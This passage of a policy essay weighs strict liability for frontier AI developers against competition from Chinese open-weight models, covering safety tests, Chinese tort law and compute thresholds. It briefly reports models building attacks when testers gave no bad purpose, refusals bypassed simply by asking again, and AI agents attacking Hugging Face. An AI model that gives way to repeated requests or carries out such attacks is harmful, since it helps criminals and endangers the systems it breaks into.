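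CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was more mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded, but the model held up less well than American closed models against attacks CAISI developed specially. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused requests to build working attacks when testers stated no bad purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks either. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

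These tests show the least help a determined criminal could get from an open-weight model, because he can download it and remove its refusals altogether. He can't do that to a model that stays on Anthropic's servers.

These ratios are not the rivals' *k* in the break-even formula, because a careless developer's model may also be less capable. Suppose an American model complies with 8 percent of malicious requests and half the resulting attacks work, while a Chinese model complies with 94 percent but only 5 percent of the attacks work. Out of 100 requests, the American model produces four successful attacks and the Chinese one about five, so *k* is about 1.2. If a quarter of the next Chinese model's attacks work, *k* rises to nearly 6.

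Displacement adds to the danger only if it leads someone to use a foreign model instead of an American one. A criminal can already download the Chinese model Kimi, whatever the law in Ohio. The users whom liability might push toward Chinese models are mostly ordinary businesses. A hospital that switched its scheduling agent to a more easily hijacked model would face a greater risk of data theft, but seldom a greater risk of catastrophe.

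The same open-weight models can help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, calls that overstated, because criminals change tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

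### How the companies behave

Tests of a finished model give little evidence of how carefully the company trained it or whether the company can contain it. The worst publicly known incidents of 2026, including the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, involved American developers. No comparable incident at a Chinese laboratory has become public, but that is weak evidence of care. Australia learned of its intrusion only because OpenAI reported it, and a Chinese company might not have reported it.

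These incidents are also relevant to *k*. If American developers were already taking large risks before the rule, a foreign developer would have to be very reckless to be several times worse.

### What a Chinese developer owes at home

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, generally requires a victim to prove fault, but it has exceptions that resemble American strict liability. Article 1236 makes anyone who harms others through a highly dangerous activity liable. The articles that follow cover nuclear plants, aircraft, explosives, poisons, high-voltage work and high-speed railways. Since Article 1236 names no particular activity, a Chinese court could in theory extend it to training frontier AI, much as Weil wants American courts to extend the law on abnormally dangerous activities.

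No Chinese court is known to have done so, and an early ruling suggests courts may be reluctant to. A chatbot gave a man wrong information about a university and, when he objected, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. He sued its developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in a case that became public in January 2026. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault, and it found that the company had taken reasonable care. It refused to apply strict liability partly because generated information isn't usually highly dangerous in the Code's sense. That reasoning might not apply to an agent that shuts down a power grid.

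Chinese developers face a liability standard close to negligence at home, as American developers mostly do now, but damages in China are smaller. The main payment for a death is 20 years of average local urban income, or roughly 1 million yuan (about $150,000) at the national average. American juries often award millions of dollars.

Chinese regulation adds little protection for foreigners. The government's 2023 measures on generative AI require some providers to pass a security assessment, but the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. Someone hurt in Ohio could in principle sue in China and ask the court to apply Ohio's law, because China's choice-of-law statute generally calls for the law of the place where the wrong occurred. That possibility is unlikely to make a developer spend much on precautions.

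### Rivals below the ARCH Act's threshold

Epoch AI's published estimates of training compute put every Chinese model they cover below the ARCH Act's suggested threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Model | Developer's country | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | China | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
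| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | 1.5 × 10^25, speculative | 15% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | United States | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 66% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | United States | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 500% |

The estimates stop in May 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. Even Z.ai's delayed flagship might stay under the threshold. It has about 3 trillion parameters, but models of this kind use only a fraction of them for each token, or word fragment. The main training run takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use per token of training data. If the model used 100 billion parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, the total would be 3 × 10^25 operations. Later stages of training would add to that.

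The test applies to the company, so after one large enough training run, the Act covers all of the company's models that are capable of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI would be covered if any of its runs had crossed the threshold, even if GPT-5's did not. A single run of that size at Alibaba would extend coverage to its smaller models too. Until Alibaba does such a run, the Act would not make it pay for a catastrophe in Ohio, even if an Ohio court had jurisdiction and the company was willing to pay.

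Suppose an American company stops paying OpenAI and runs DeepSeek V4 Pro on an American cloud. If the model causes a catastrophe, nobody in the supply chain is strictly liable, because the Act exempts DeepSeek, the cloud host and the user. But if DeepSeek had distilled the model from one of OpenAI's, OpenAI could owe the whole loss. It probably couldn't use the Act to recover a share from DeepSeek, because the Act's chain of responsible developers includes only those above the threshold. So the Act creates the unequal costs that the objection depends on in the American market, where its drafters most needed to avoid them.

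Lowering the computing threshold would help only for a while. A threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, would cover Alibaba but narrowly miss DeepSeek. Training computation is also a poor guide to ability when models are several years apart. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's original GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations in training, more than three times as many as Kimi K2.5, yet Kimi scores 22 points higher on Epoch's index. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores only 8 points higher than GPT-5. A legislature could instead cover any developer whose model is as capable as one already covered, although courts might still lack jurisdiction over a foreign publisher of open weights.

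### How each side can read this

Critics of strict liability can argue that a foreign replacement for American models is already available in the United States, at less than half the price and with weaker safeguards. Its developers face modest damages at home, and the leading proposal does not cover them. Export controls don't affect weights that are already on American servers. Foreign models trail American ones by four to eight months, which gives hospitals little time to prepare for each new generation of attacks.

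Supporters can answer that, given the same price gap, a few percent of extra cost would matter little, and that the most dangerous capabilities still appear first at American companies, which the rule would cover. If those companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to distil and too few chips to take the lead. Supporters can add that the threshold is a drafting mistake that a legislature can correct before passing the bill.

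The critics have better evidence about the use of existing models, while the supporters have better evidence about who could train the next ones. The supporters' evidence may soon be out of date. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If Chinese hardware can do this, American chip controls will no longer keep foreign developers from taking over frontier work that a liability rule discourages at home.
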